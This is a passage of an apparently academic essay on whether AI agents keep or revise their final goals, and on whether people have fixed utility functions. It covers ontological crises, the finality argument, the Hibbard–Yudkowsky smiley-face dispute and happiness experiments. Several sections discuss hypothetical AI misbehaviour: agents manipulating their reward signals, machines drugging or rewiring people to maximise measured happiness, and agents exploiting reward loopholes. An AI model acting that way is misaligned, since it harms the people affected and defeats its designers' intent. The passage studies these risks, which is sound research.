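New knowledge can also show that a goal refers to something that doesn't exist. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose they had told an agent to clear the phlogiston from the air in a mine. Once the agent learned modern chemistry, it could read the instruction as the chemists understood it and conclude that there is no phlogiston and nothing to do. Or it could ask what they would have meant if they had known about oxygen. They may have wanted the miners to be able to breathe, or the lamps to stay lit, and electric lamps would now stay lit in air the miners couldn't breathe. Totschnig compares this choice to the long dispute over whether to read a constitution as its framers did.

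Tegmark gives the example of an AI designed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, then studies human consciousness and concludes that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already named this problem and treated it mathematically. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, its old utility function assigns no values to them, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly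 defined objects, it can't tell which states to prefer.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal is defined by a signal may manipulate the signal.

De Blanc's own solution is to translate the goal. A map $\phi$ gives the probability that each state $s'$ in the new model corresponds to each state $s$ in the old one. The new utility of a state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

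$$U'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U(s)$$

To find $\phi$, a program searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that make the models' predictions match as closely as possible. These predictions cover which state follows each action and what the agent would sense in each state. The program calculates the mismatch using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

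De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten searches and its effect on the agent's goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the old square 2.

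| New square | Matching old square | New score if the goal was old square 4 | New score if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still walks to the right end of the longer corridor. The other goal is harder to translate, because square 2 of the old corridor was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and those descriptions fit different squares in the new one. Under the map, the agent prefers the square next to the left end, even if the designer had wanted it two steps from the right end. The old utility function could not record which description mattered, because both referred to the same square.

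De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and would take too much computation for large models. But it shows that an agent needn't be free to choose a new goal when its old one stops making sense. Its designers could give it a rule for translating goals, though they might not foresee what the rule would produce.

### Reinterpreting a goal and replacing it

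Defenders of goal preservation can accept these examples and say that the agent has kept its goal and only learned more about what it involves. Totschnig anticipates this reply and argues that it would do little to reassure the designers. People have held many different worldviews, and a superhuman AI's might be stranger than any of them, so nobody can predict how it would interpret its instructions. He concludes that, for practical purposes, an agent that reinterprets its goal is choosing its own goal.

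Reinterpretation could defeat a designer's plans, but it doesn't refute the finality argument, which concerns whether an agent would knowingly replace its goal. The forum discussion *which values are stable under ontology* illustrates the difference with a boy who comes home expecting a cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake it. His beliefs have changed, but he still wants cake and might bake one himself. One commenter thinks a believer who stops believing in God is like the boy. Another disagrees, because many believers think God's existence makes other things good, so losing their faith may also take away their reason for valuing those things.

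Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that we should normally reinterpret a value when we learn that what we value is made of something unexpected. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that there is no real warmth to care about, or that warmth was this motion all along and is still as good. The article recommends the second response and treats happiness the same way. Learning that happiness is neurons firing would be no reason to stop caring whether people are happy.

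According to Arbital, an agent that learns the physics of heat could consistently either stop valuing warmth or keep valuing it. In either case it would have no reason to switch, so learning the physics doesn't determine what it will value. People can consult their intuitions, but an artificial agent's response would depend on its design or training.

Reinterpreting a value can also change behaviour a great deal. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes an egoist who cares only about their own pleasure, then accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist can no longer single out one future person as "me", so a reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are partly them. The egoist might now make sacrifices for people they used to ignore, without having been persuaded to be less selfish.

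It is unclear how much ordinary human experience can tell us about such crises. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear example, in which a person has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of the world. The forum post *ontological crisis in humans* doubts that this is a severe case, because the former believer still sees a world of people and objects. It compares people with a robot that collects spare change. When a prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with particle physics, its utility function no longer recognises anything as a coin, and the robot crashes. People who learn physics avoid this by keeping their everyday model and consulting the physics only when they need it. If so, few people have ever replaced their whole model of the world, and we can't learn from human experience what a mind that did so would value.

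### Whether a goal needs a justification

Totschnig argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and what its own goal means. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would therefore ask what value they serve, and would not pursue them if it found none. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible.

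The values an intelligent agent would adopt depend on where values come from, which philosophers dispute. The source might be the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution or its own will. Totschnig claims that on any of these four accounts, we should expect the agent to change the goal it was given. People of sound mind sometimes change their goals too. An activist, for example, may turn to family life because she has reached a new view of what gives a life value.

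This view is weakest in assuming that an agent will give up a goal once it knows the goal lacks justification. An agent built to make paperclips could understand justification as well as any philosopher. But its present goal is only to make paperclips, so learning that they serve no higher value gives it no reason to stop. It would stop only if it already cared about having justified goals.

Petersen turns a general point David Hume made in the eighteenth century into a dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard, and that standard seems to have been the agent's real final goal. If the agent has no reason, the change is arbitrary. On this reasoning, the "higher value" in Totschnig's argument would be the true final goal, and the finality argument would apply to that value instead.

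Totschnig cites Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement*, in support of the idea that an artificial agent might reject its rules. Podschwadek imagines a maintenance robot, MU14, whose way is blocked by a slightly drunk colleague called Frank. The robot has three relevant beliefs:

- it could clear the doorway by using its taser on Frank;
- doing so would be morally wrong;
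- it is right to treat that moral belief as binding.

MU14 leaves Frank alone because of the third belief. But it can reflect on that belief, and might reject it if it notices that moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict. Podschwadek argues that an agent deserves moral praise only if it could have decided otherwise, so a machine that can earn praise could also choose to act immorally. Manufacturers might try to stop such a machine from questioning its moral rules, but that may be impossible without restricting the rest of its reasoning.

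Podschwadek also acknowledges that the robot will act on beliefs like these only if it has a desire, or something that works like one. MU14 starts with a desire to follow moral rules, which its designers chose not to make permanent. The example shows that designers could build an agent that revises its goals, but not that every sufficiently intelligent agent would do so.

Tegmark's argument from evolution has a similar gap. He suggests that an AI that understood itself might find its designers' goal banal, just as people who use contraception find the goal of spreading their genes banal. But those people never had that goal, and by Tegmark's own account they feel loyal only to their emotional preferences. The comparison works if training leaves an AI with preferences that differ from its designers' goal. If the AI judges outcomes by that goal, the goal is more like the preferences people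 stay loyal to.

Petersen thinks Hume's dilemma can be avoided because an agent can improve its final goals by making them fit better with one another and with its beliefs. This coherence can guide its reasoning without being a further goal. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips from a certain material has to reconsider that goal if it learns that the material doesn't exist.

Petersen applies this to Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story, who comes to value good cheer more than money. One could say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and only found a better way to get it. Petersen replies, following Aristotle, that "happiness" is too vague to guide anyone until they work out what it consists of. So there is no sharp line between discovering one's final goal and finding the means to a vague one. If people's objective has always been happiness, it may seem constant only because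 the word covers both the miser's life and the generous one. A designer who gave an AI the goal of happiness would leave most of the decisions still to be made.

However, coherence alone wouldn't keep an agent from having a terrible goal. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible and is perfectly consistent about it.

### Autonomy with a constant goal

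Dennis questions whether an agent needs to change its final goal to count as autonomous. An AI whose constant aim is the good of humanity might make paperclips until there are enough, then turn to something more useful, and keep choosing new projects. Totschnig would presumably say that such an AI lacks full autonomy, but Dennis thinks many people would call it autonomous.

The dispute is partly about what "autonomous" means, but it also affects what designers can hope to build. In Totschnig's account, the AI discovers its values for itself. Dennis points out that designers might instead impose the values and let the AI choose its goals based on them. If designers could specify those values accurately, the AI could be both autonomous and friendly, though Dennis doesn't claim that anyone knows how to do this.

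Dennis also gives practical reasons to doubt that goals would last. An agent's model of the world is never perfect, so it might change its utility function by accident, even if it would never choose an action that it expected to have that effect. Suppose an agent rewrites its own program 1,000 times, and each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering its goal unnoticed. The chance that the goal survives them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because their realistic agent correctly predicts how its changed self will act. An agent that knew about the danger would have good reason to check its rewrites more carefully or make fewer of them.

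Real systems may also not look for the best action. An agent with little time may take the first plan that is good enough, and many older AI systems have goals that are either met or not met, such as making enough paperclips. Suppose an agent accepts any plan that should make at least 80 paperclips. It could keep its goal and make 100, or follow a plan that makes 85 and changes the agent's goal along the way. Both plans meet the threshold, so it might choose either.

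### What would follow for runaway and obedient machines

If Totschnig is right, we needn't fear an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, because an agent intelligent enough to do that would understand the goal differently or see that it was pointless. But we also couldn't make a superhuman AI serve people for ever by giving it the right goal.

The bad news is better supported, because it requires only that an agent's understanding of its goal could change in ways its designers can't predict. The cases of the mine and the corridor make that plausible. The good news requires the agent to give up a trivial goal before doing great harm, and then to adopt something better. Unpredictability doesn't make either step likely. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that even if we created artificial moral agents, they might not share our values.

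Petersen gives the most detailed reason for hope. An agent unsure of its goal would have to work out what it was for, and its designers would be an obvious source of evidence. Software is easy to copy and alter, so the agent would see no sharp boundary between its own aims and those of its successors. Petersen argues that it would come to see its designers' aims the same way and would eventually try to reconcile everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning. Each step is plausible, but the argument works only if they all hold. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

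Tegmark is more pessimistic, arguing that the only goals sure to stay well defined however much an AI learns are those stated in purely physical terms, such as the arrangement of particles. We know of no such goal whose pursuit would guarantee humanity's survival, and an AI could probably achieve most of them better by using our atoms for something else.

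## The view that people have no fixed happiness or utility function

A person's objective can be compared with an artificial agent's only if the person has one. Writers who make the comparison disagree about what that objective is and how long it lasts, but most assume that people have a happiness function, a reward signal or a set of final goals. Some psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists doubt this. If they are right, people cannot serve as an example of an agent that keeps its objective or of one that changes it.

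Their doubts come down to four claims, which are easy to run together:

- **Inconsistency.** People's choices contradict one another, so no single utility function fits them all.
- **Incomparability.** People can't rank some of the things they value against each other.
- **Construction.** People often have no preference until someone asks for one, and then put one together on the spot.
- **Ambiguity.** Even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation fits many different sets of wants.

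The claims of inconsistency, incomparability, construction and ambiguity could each be true without the others. Someone who never contradicts herself may still be unable to rank two careers, and an observer could still misread what she wants. Only inconsistency and incomparability suggest that people have no utility function. Construction suggests that their utility function isn't fixed, and ambiguity suggests that nobody could work it out from their behaviour.

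### Choices that contradict one another

The economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle that shows what inconsistency means here. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $5 million.

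Suppose nothing has utility 0, the million has utility $a$, and the \$5 million has utility $b$. Someone who takes the certain million must have $a > 0.89a + 0.10b$, which simplifies to $0.11a > 0.10b$. Someone who chooses the chance at \$5 million in the second choice must have $0.10b > 0.11a$. No values of $a$ and $b$ satisfy both inequalities.

These choices violate the independence axiom, one of the conditions preferences must meet before a reward function can represent them. Abel and colleagues point out that a designer who writes a reward function therefore rules out some attitudes to risk that people have.

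People disagree about what mistake, if any, these choices involve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that when psychologists asked people which answers to Allais's puzzle were rational, they disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The paper also describes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine.

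AI researchers often allow for human error by treating it as random noise. The usual formula, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses, makes the probability of a choice $c$ depend on its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, a person with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with a $\beta$ of 3 about 95% of the time.

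This works for occasional slips but not for mistakes people make repeatedly. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, even though they understand the rule. Suppose a child does this eight times out of ten. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula implies that the child values two treats about 1.4 units more than five.

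### Goods with no common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not think them equally good.

Suppose a person is torn between moving and staying, and someone offers them $100 to move. If the two options had been equally good to them, they would now choose to move. If they are as torn as before, no utility function can describe them, because moving with the $100 would have to score higher than moving without it, but both would have to score the same as staying.

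Reward functions have the same limit. Abel and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. Happiness and justice may also be comparable only in some respect. Experiments cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* have found that there are options people don't rank against each other.

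The choice a person eventually has to make need not reveal a ranking of the options, although an economist might say it does. People can also choose by tossing a coin, and the result doesn't show which option they value more.

Someone with such a gap could lose money, as Omohundro's traveller did. They could exchange moving with $100 for staying, then exchange staying for moving without the $100. They can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up. Unlike the traveller, they don't have to drop any of their preferences.

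A designer could represent such a person with two scores instead of one. Staying might score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, while moving scores 1 for freedom and 8 for security. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, so neither beats the other. The $100 might raise moving's security score to 8.1. Moving with the money would then beat moving without it, but still wouldn't beat staying.

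Two scores are probably far too few to describe what a person values. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that natural selection gave living things many partial values, each of which stands in for selection. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Other values guard against different dangers or meet different needs, and they often conflict. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, Heylighen thinks an organism succeeds by keeping many connected variables within limits rather than by maximizing one quantity.

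Heylighen uses shopping as an example. A buyer may care about price, safety, looks, reliability, sustainability and much else, and how much each matters may depend on the others. With 24 criteria, each rated only good or bad, there are 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, combinations to rank. Heylighen concludes that nobody could specify a complete utility function for real decisions.

People might have a fixed utility function without being able to state it, just as native speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state. Even Ashby's organism has a simple utility function, which scores 1 when every variable is within its limits and 0 otherwise. But it would be indifferent between all safe states, which is very different from seeking as much happiness as possible. The limits of computation also apply to brains, so people probably aren't maximising a function that would take too long to work out.

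### Preferences that people make on the spot

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) describes an experiment on how well people know their preferences. Men looked at photographs of two women's faces and said which they preferred. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly gave him the other one instead. Many of the men happily explained why they had picked a face they had actually rejected.

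The men may still have had a real preference at the start and invented only the reasons for it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention surveys in which changing the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. These surveys are better evidence that people construct their preferences as well as their reasons.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that people often decide by evaluating their options in several ways, weighing those evaluations against one another, and then choosing. For example, two friends picking a film may judge one funnier and the other more moving, and keep those judgements all week. If they give more weight to humour on Friday, after a hard day at work, and more to how moving a film is on Sunday, their preference reverses even though their opinion of each film is the same. Sometimes they may find no way to weigh the two qualities, which leaves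 a gap in their preferences.

New circumstances force people to construct preferences too. Sotala gives an example from American law, under which landowners traditionally owned everything above their land, without limit. Before aeroplanes, landowners had never had to weigh control of their land against other people's wish to fly over it, and the old rule did not settle the question. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A list of what landowners preferred in 1850 would not have been enough to predict this, because it would have left out why they wanted to control their land.

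Gershman (2025) goes further in *Subjective functions* and suggests that the ability to make up new objectives may be an important part of human intelligence. Children often invent goals. In one experiment, researchers fixed some pencils to a wall within easy reach of young children and others so high that the children had to jump. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children told to play were more willing to jump because they had set themselves a different task.

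Gershman proposes a rule for choosing goals. People pick the goal $g$ that promises the most pleasant surprise, so the score of a goal is

$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

where $V_g$ is how well the person would really do at it and $\hat{V}_g$ is how well they expect to do. Suppose a girl has three jigsaws. She has finished one many times, so she would score 0.9 and expects 0.9. Another is far too hard, so she would score 0 and expects 0. The last is new, and she would score 0.6 but expects only 0.2. It therefore has a surprise value of 0.4, while the other two have none, and she chooses it. Once she has mastered it, her expectation catches up and she looks for something else.

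On this account, the girl is always replacing her goals, so nobody could describe what she wants by listing them. But Gershman's rule for replacing them stays the same, so she has a fixed objective of a more abstract kind. This objective resembles happiness as Daswani and Leike defined it for artificial agents.

### One set of choices and several sets of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn about someone's wants from behaviour alone, even with unlimited observations. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ contains what the person wants. The planner $p$ is the person's way of turning wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in each situation:

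$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

Suppose Ben always has a third drink at parties and always wakes up with a hangover. The table gives four explanations, and in each, skipping the third drink scores 0.

| Explanation | Reward for the drink | Reward for the hangover | How Ben chooses | Score for drinking |
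|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest total | 1 |
| Ben is short-sighted | 3 | −5 | Takes the highest total, but counts tomorrow at half | 0.5 |
| Ben wants the opposite and always chooses badly | −3 | 5 | Takes the lowest total, and counts tomorrow at half | −0.5 |
| Ben wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Drinks whatever the rewards are | 0 |

Ben drinks in every case, but how a friend would help him depends on why he drinks. The friend of a rational Ben would pour the drink, and the friend of a short-sighted Ben would hide the bottle. If Ben disliked the drink and liked the hangover, the friend would look for a way to give him the hangover without the drink.

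More parties would not help the friend decide between the four explanations, because all four predict the same behaviour at every party. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Scientists normally handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and show that choosing the simplest theory doesn't help here. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce what Ben does. "Ben is rational and wants to do whatever he does" adds only a few lines to that information, so it is almost as short as an explanation can be. The version in which Ben wants the opposite needs only two more minus signs than the short-sighted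 one.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than these, because it also has to specify which of Ben's actions are mistakes and how large each one is. For anchoring alone, it would have to explain why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The usual method of favouring simple theories halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit of length, so an explanation 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

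Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, because many attempts to find a short one have failed. Their result about the opposite wants is firmer and holds for any programming language that can express a minus sign briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann think there is still hope of working out what people want from how they behave. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One might be that a man who wakes up every morning regretting his third drink of the night before probably didn't want it, all things considered. An AI would need assumptions like this before it could learn what people want by watching them.

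Butlin also finds several candidates for Ben's utility function inside his head, so looking there doesn't single one out. People value things in their choices, in attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good, in the estimates that the brain's learning systems attach to actions, and in basic dispositions such as taking pleasure in something. A smoker may choose a cigarette, wish she didn't want it, have learning systems that rate lighting it highly, and hardly enjoy it.

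Butlin thinks the closest thing people have to a reward function is the set of innate dispositions that guide learning. These dispositions would cover food, injury and some kinds of company, while a taste for ice cream or books has to be learned. But many psychologists think the brain has more than one system for learning values. People would have no unique reward function if those systems use different rewards, and none at all if reinforcement learning is a poor model of the brain.

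### A machine told to make people happy

These problems become practical when someone tries to make human happiness a machine's objective, as Hibbard (2001) proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines*. Hibbard argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them, so designers should instead give machines an emotion, love for all humans. They would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more powerful machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy.

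Hibbard saw a danger in summarizing people's happiness as a single number. If eight people rate their happiness at 8 and two rate it at 2, the average is 6.8, and a machine could raise it to 8 by letting the two unhappy people die. Hibbard therefore wanted machines to care for people as a mother cares for her children, valuing each one and giving the most attention to whichever needs it.

Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would learn the wrong thing. He predicted in an email, quoted in Hibbard (2003), that it would drug people or make "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. In a book chapter he circulated in 2006, he asked whether it would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

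Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* sets out the reasoning with a story, which may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on photographs it had not seen, but failed when the army tried it, because all the pictures of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds.

Many rules can fit the same examples. A black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two high has 16 possible forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the forms, 64 rules still fit, and for each of the other six forms, half of those rules classify it as a smile. With real photographs, far more rules would fit. Which one a machine learns depends on how it generalises, and its examples would not have included a microscopic smiley face labelled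 as a non-smile.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered by email that the machine would not inspect its instructions and correct them, because "the AI *is* the code". While the machine was weak, he argued, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so they would not notice its mistake. Once it was powerful, he said, nobody could correct it. Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky had given examples of particular systems failing but had not demonstrated a general problem.

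Yudkowsky is right that a machine could tell smiley faces from people and still get reward from both, just as people know that sweetener isn't sugar and enjoy it anyway. Hibbard was right that better training could exclude smiley faces. But Yudkowsky also argues in his essay that even a perfect smile detector would be a bad objective, because a powerful machine could fix people's faces in permanent smiles.

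The essay also connects this dispute to the claim that people construct their preferences. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off a patient's life support, because nobody then had faced the question. People have to work out an answer when the case arises. If so, even careful designers can't supply enough examples in advance, because some of the answers don't exist yet.

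Hibbard had already revised the plan in 2004. One part of the machine would keep learning what human happiness is, guided by the agreement of the people it recognised, while another part learned how to produce it. Yudkowsky thought this didn't solve the problem, because the machine could make things that it counted as people and that always agreed.

By 2015 Hibbard accepted that a machine built to the 2001 plan might alter people to make them express more happiness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes judging each possible future by the values of people as they are now. The machine would build a detailed model of every person, use it to predict how that person would rate each future from 0 to 1, and average the ratings. Suppose curing a disease scores 0.8 both with people today and with people afterwards. Operating on everyone's brain might score 1 with the people it produced but only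 0.1 with people today, so the machine would cure the disease. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent similarly protects its own utility function by using its current one to judge futures.

This removes the incentive to alter people, but it assumes that each person has a rating to give. Someone torn between freedom and security would have to invent a number, which might depend on how the machine phrased the question. Hibbard expects averaging to cancel such inconsistencies. It would cancel random ones, but if the wording made everyone rate a future 0.1 too high, the average would also be 0.1 too high, however many people took part.

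Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and attacked the whole class of stories in which machines make people happy against their will. In one, a machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore argues that we would doubt the sanity of a person who suggested this, so it is strange to call a machine that does it superintelligent.

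Loosemore mainly argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its evidence incomplete and its reasoning sometimes wrong. If everyone protested against the jars, it should suspect that it had made a mistake. The stories make sense only if the machine ignores its own fallibility, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Yudkowsky had considered a machine that checks its plans with its programmers, and feared that it would rewire their brains to make them agree. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to check before acting would rewire their brains first.

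Loosemore also thinks the stories assume an outdated design, in which one explicit goal controls everything. People instead settle on actions that satisfy many weak constraints at once. A machine built like that would have no single goal whose faulty wording could lead to disaster.

The argument from error works if the machine is trying to find out what its programmers meant, but not if it is trying to produce whatever its detector counts as happiness. In the second case, the machine could fully understand the protests without being mistaken about its own goal. The argument about design is more persuasive, and resembles Heylighen's picture of organisms with many partial values. Heylighen adds that language models implicitly pick up human values from their training text, so they would be unlikely to confuse smiley faces with happiness. But Heylighen also accepts that the general problem is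 real. AI agents exploit loopholes in their reward functions, and teachers judged by exam results teach to the test.

### What a utility function can still describe

One defence of the idea that people have a utility function is that the function can be as complicated as we like. Hibbard points out that a utility function can represent any preferences that are complete and consistently ordered, and that preferences without those properties may not determine a best outcome. A utility function can also score whole histories. A reward that depends only on the present situation can't express a wish to keep promises unless that situation includes a record of them, but a utility function over histories can give lower scores to histories with broken promises.

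A more detailed description of the outcomes can even make Allais's choices consistent. Suppose that getting nothing feels worse to someone who has just turned down a certain million. Let $a$ be 1 and $b$ be 1.2, and let getting nothing after turning down the million be worth −2. The first gamble is then worth 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.12 and the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11. Someone who takes the certain million and then the chance of $5 million therefore maximises expected utility both times.

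The same method can turn Gershman's girl into an agent with one fixed objective. Gershman concedes that any model in which an agent picks its own goals is equivalent to an ordinary model with a fixed reward, as long as the agent's own state, such as its hunger, counts as part of the environment.

Another defence is that a utility function can be useful without being exact. Economists have had great success by assuming that people maximise one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, though critical of this assumption, suggests improving it with "resource rationality", the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Many apparent biases then look like reasonable shortcuts. An observer could give more weight to choices people make after long thought, to estimate what they would want if they were better informed and more reflective.

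These defences largely answer the claim that people's preferences are inconsistent, since contradictory choices may be consistent when described better, or may be errors around a utility function that fits fairly well. They only partly answer the claim that people construct their preferences when they choose. A fixed rule might generate a person's preferences from each new situation, but it would be nothing like a list of what the person cares about, and the person could not consult it in advance.

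The theorem that Hibbard relies on doesn't refute the claim that some options are incomparable, because it assumes that a person can rank every pair of options. An economist can assign numbers to the options that the person can't rank, but the economist is then making the decision for that person.

The ambiguity gets worse if utility functions can be as complicated as we like. If a customer buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to everything else fits the purchases but is useless for predicting the next one. A reader commenting on the essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* compares this to Earth-centred astronomy, which could fit any planet's path by adding enough circles. Assuming resource rationality reduces the ambiguity, because a person who uses limited resources well isn't trying to get the opposite of what they want. But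 an observer can't establish resource rationality from behaviour, and it is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

The essay describes a simple agent that presses one button until someone outside flips a switch, and presses another button from then on. The agent may always have wanted to press the first button, in which case the switch was like brain surgery performed against its will. It may always have wanted to press the second, in which case the switch freed it from an obligation. Or the switch may have changed which button it enjoyed. This last explanation also fits a single fixed utility function that favours the first button before the switch and the second after it. Finding a constant function that fits a person's changing life therefore does not by itself show that the person's goals stayed the same.

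## Whether happiness in people behaves like reward

Researchers cannot read a person's utility function from their behaviour, but they can ask people how happy they are and compare the answers with what has just happened to them. If happiness works like an artificial agent's reward, it should rise as people get more of what they are trying to get, and people should choose whatever brings more of it. Experiments have found both predictions partly right, and the exceptions affect which part of an artificial agent happiness resembles.

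### A gambling game that asks how happy people are

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices in a brain scanner. Each choice was between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely results, for example between getting nothing and an even chance of winning 65p or losing 36p. After every two or three choices, the players answered "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a marker along a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

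The players were winning, and finished with £28.51 on average. Their happiness went from 60 at the start to 54 at the end, a drop small enough to be chance. But it typically moved by about 17 points from one rating to the next, so it was clearly responding to something other than how much money they had.

Rutledge and colleagues found that it followed recent expectations and surprises:

$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,RPE_j$$

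If the player took the certain amount on choice $j$, $CR_j$ is that amount. If the player gambled instead, $EV_j$ is the gamble's average result and $RPE_j$ is the reward prediction error, here the actual result minus that average. The weights $w$ differ from person to person. In this formula $\gamma$ measures how much past results still affect happiness, not how much the future counts. Its average was 0.61, so a win five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of a win just now.

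The weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives typical weights of 0.52 for certain amounts, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction errors. Suppose a player gambles on £2 or nothing, which is worth £1 on average. Winning raises happiness by 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15, and getting nothing lowers it by 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45. If the gamble is instead between nothing and losing £2, the same £0 outcome raises happiness by 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45.

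The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in an average player's ratings. To check whether people were really reporting how well they thought they were doing, Rutledge and colleagues ran the game again with 22 people who could always see their total, and found the same pattern. In another version, with 21 people, the game hid the results of half the gambles. Choosing a good gamble made people happier even when they never learned the result. In a phone version, 18,420 unpaid people played for points and made over 200,000 ratings, and all three weights were again positive.

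In the equation, happiness depends on more than surprise. A certain £1 holds no surprise once the player has taken it, but it still raises happiness. Someone who took a certain £1 on every choice would settle at 0.52 / (1 − 0.61), or about 1.3, above their baseline. The offer itself may have been the surprise, because a certain £1 is better than most of what the game offers. Because the offers keep changing, it is hard to separate the pleasure of getting something from the pleasure of being offered something better than usual.

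### How well the finding has held up

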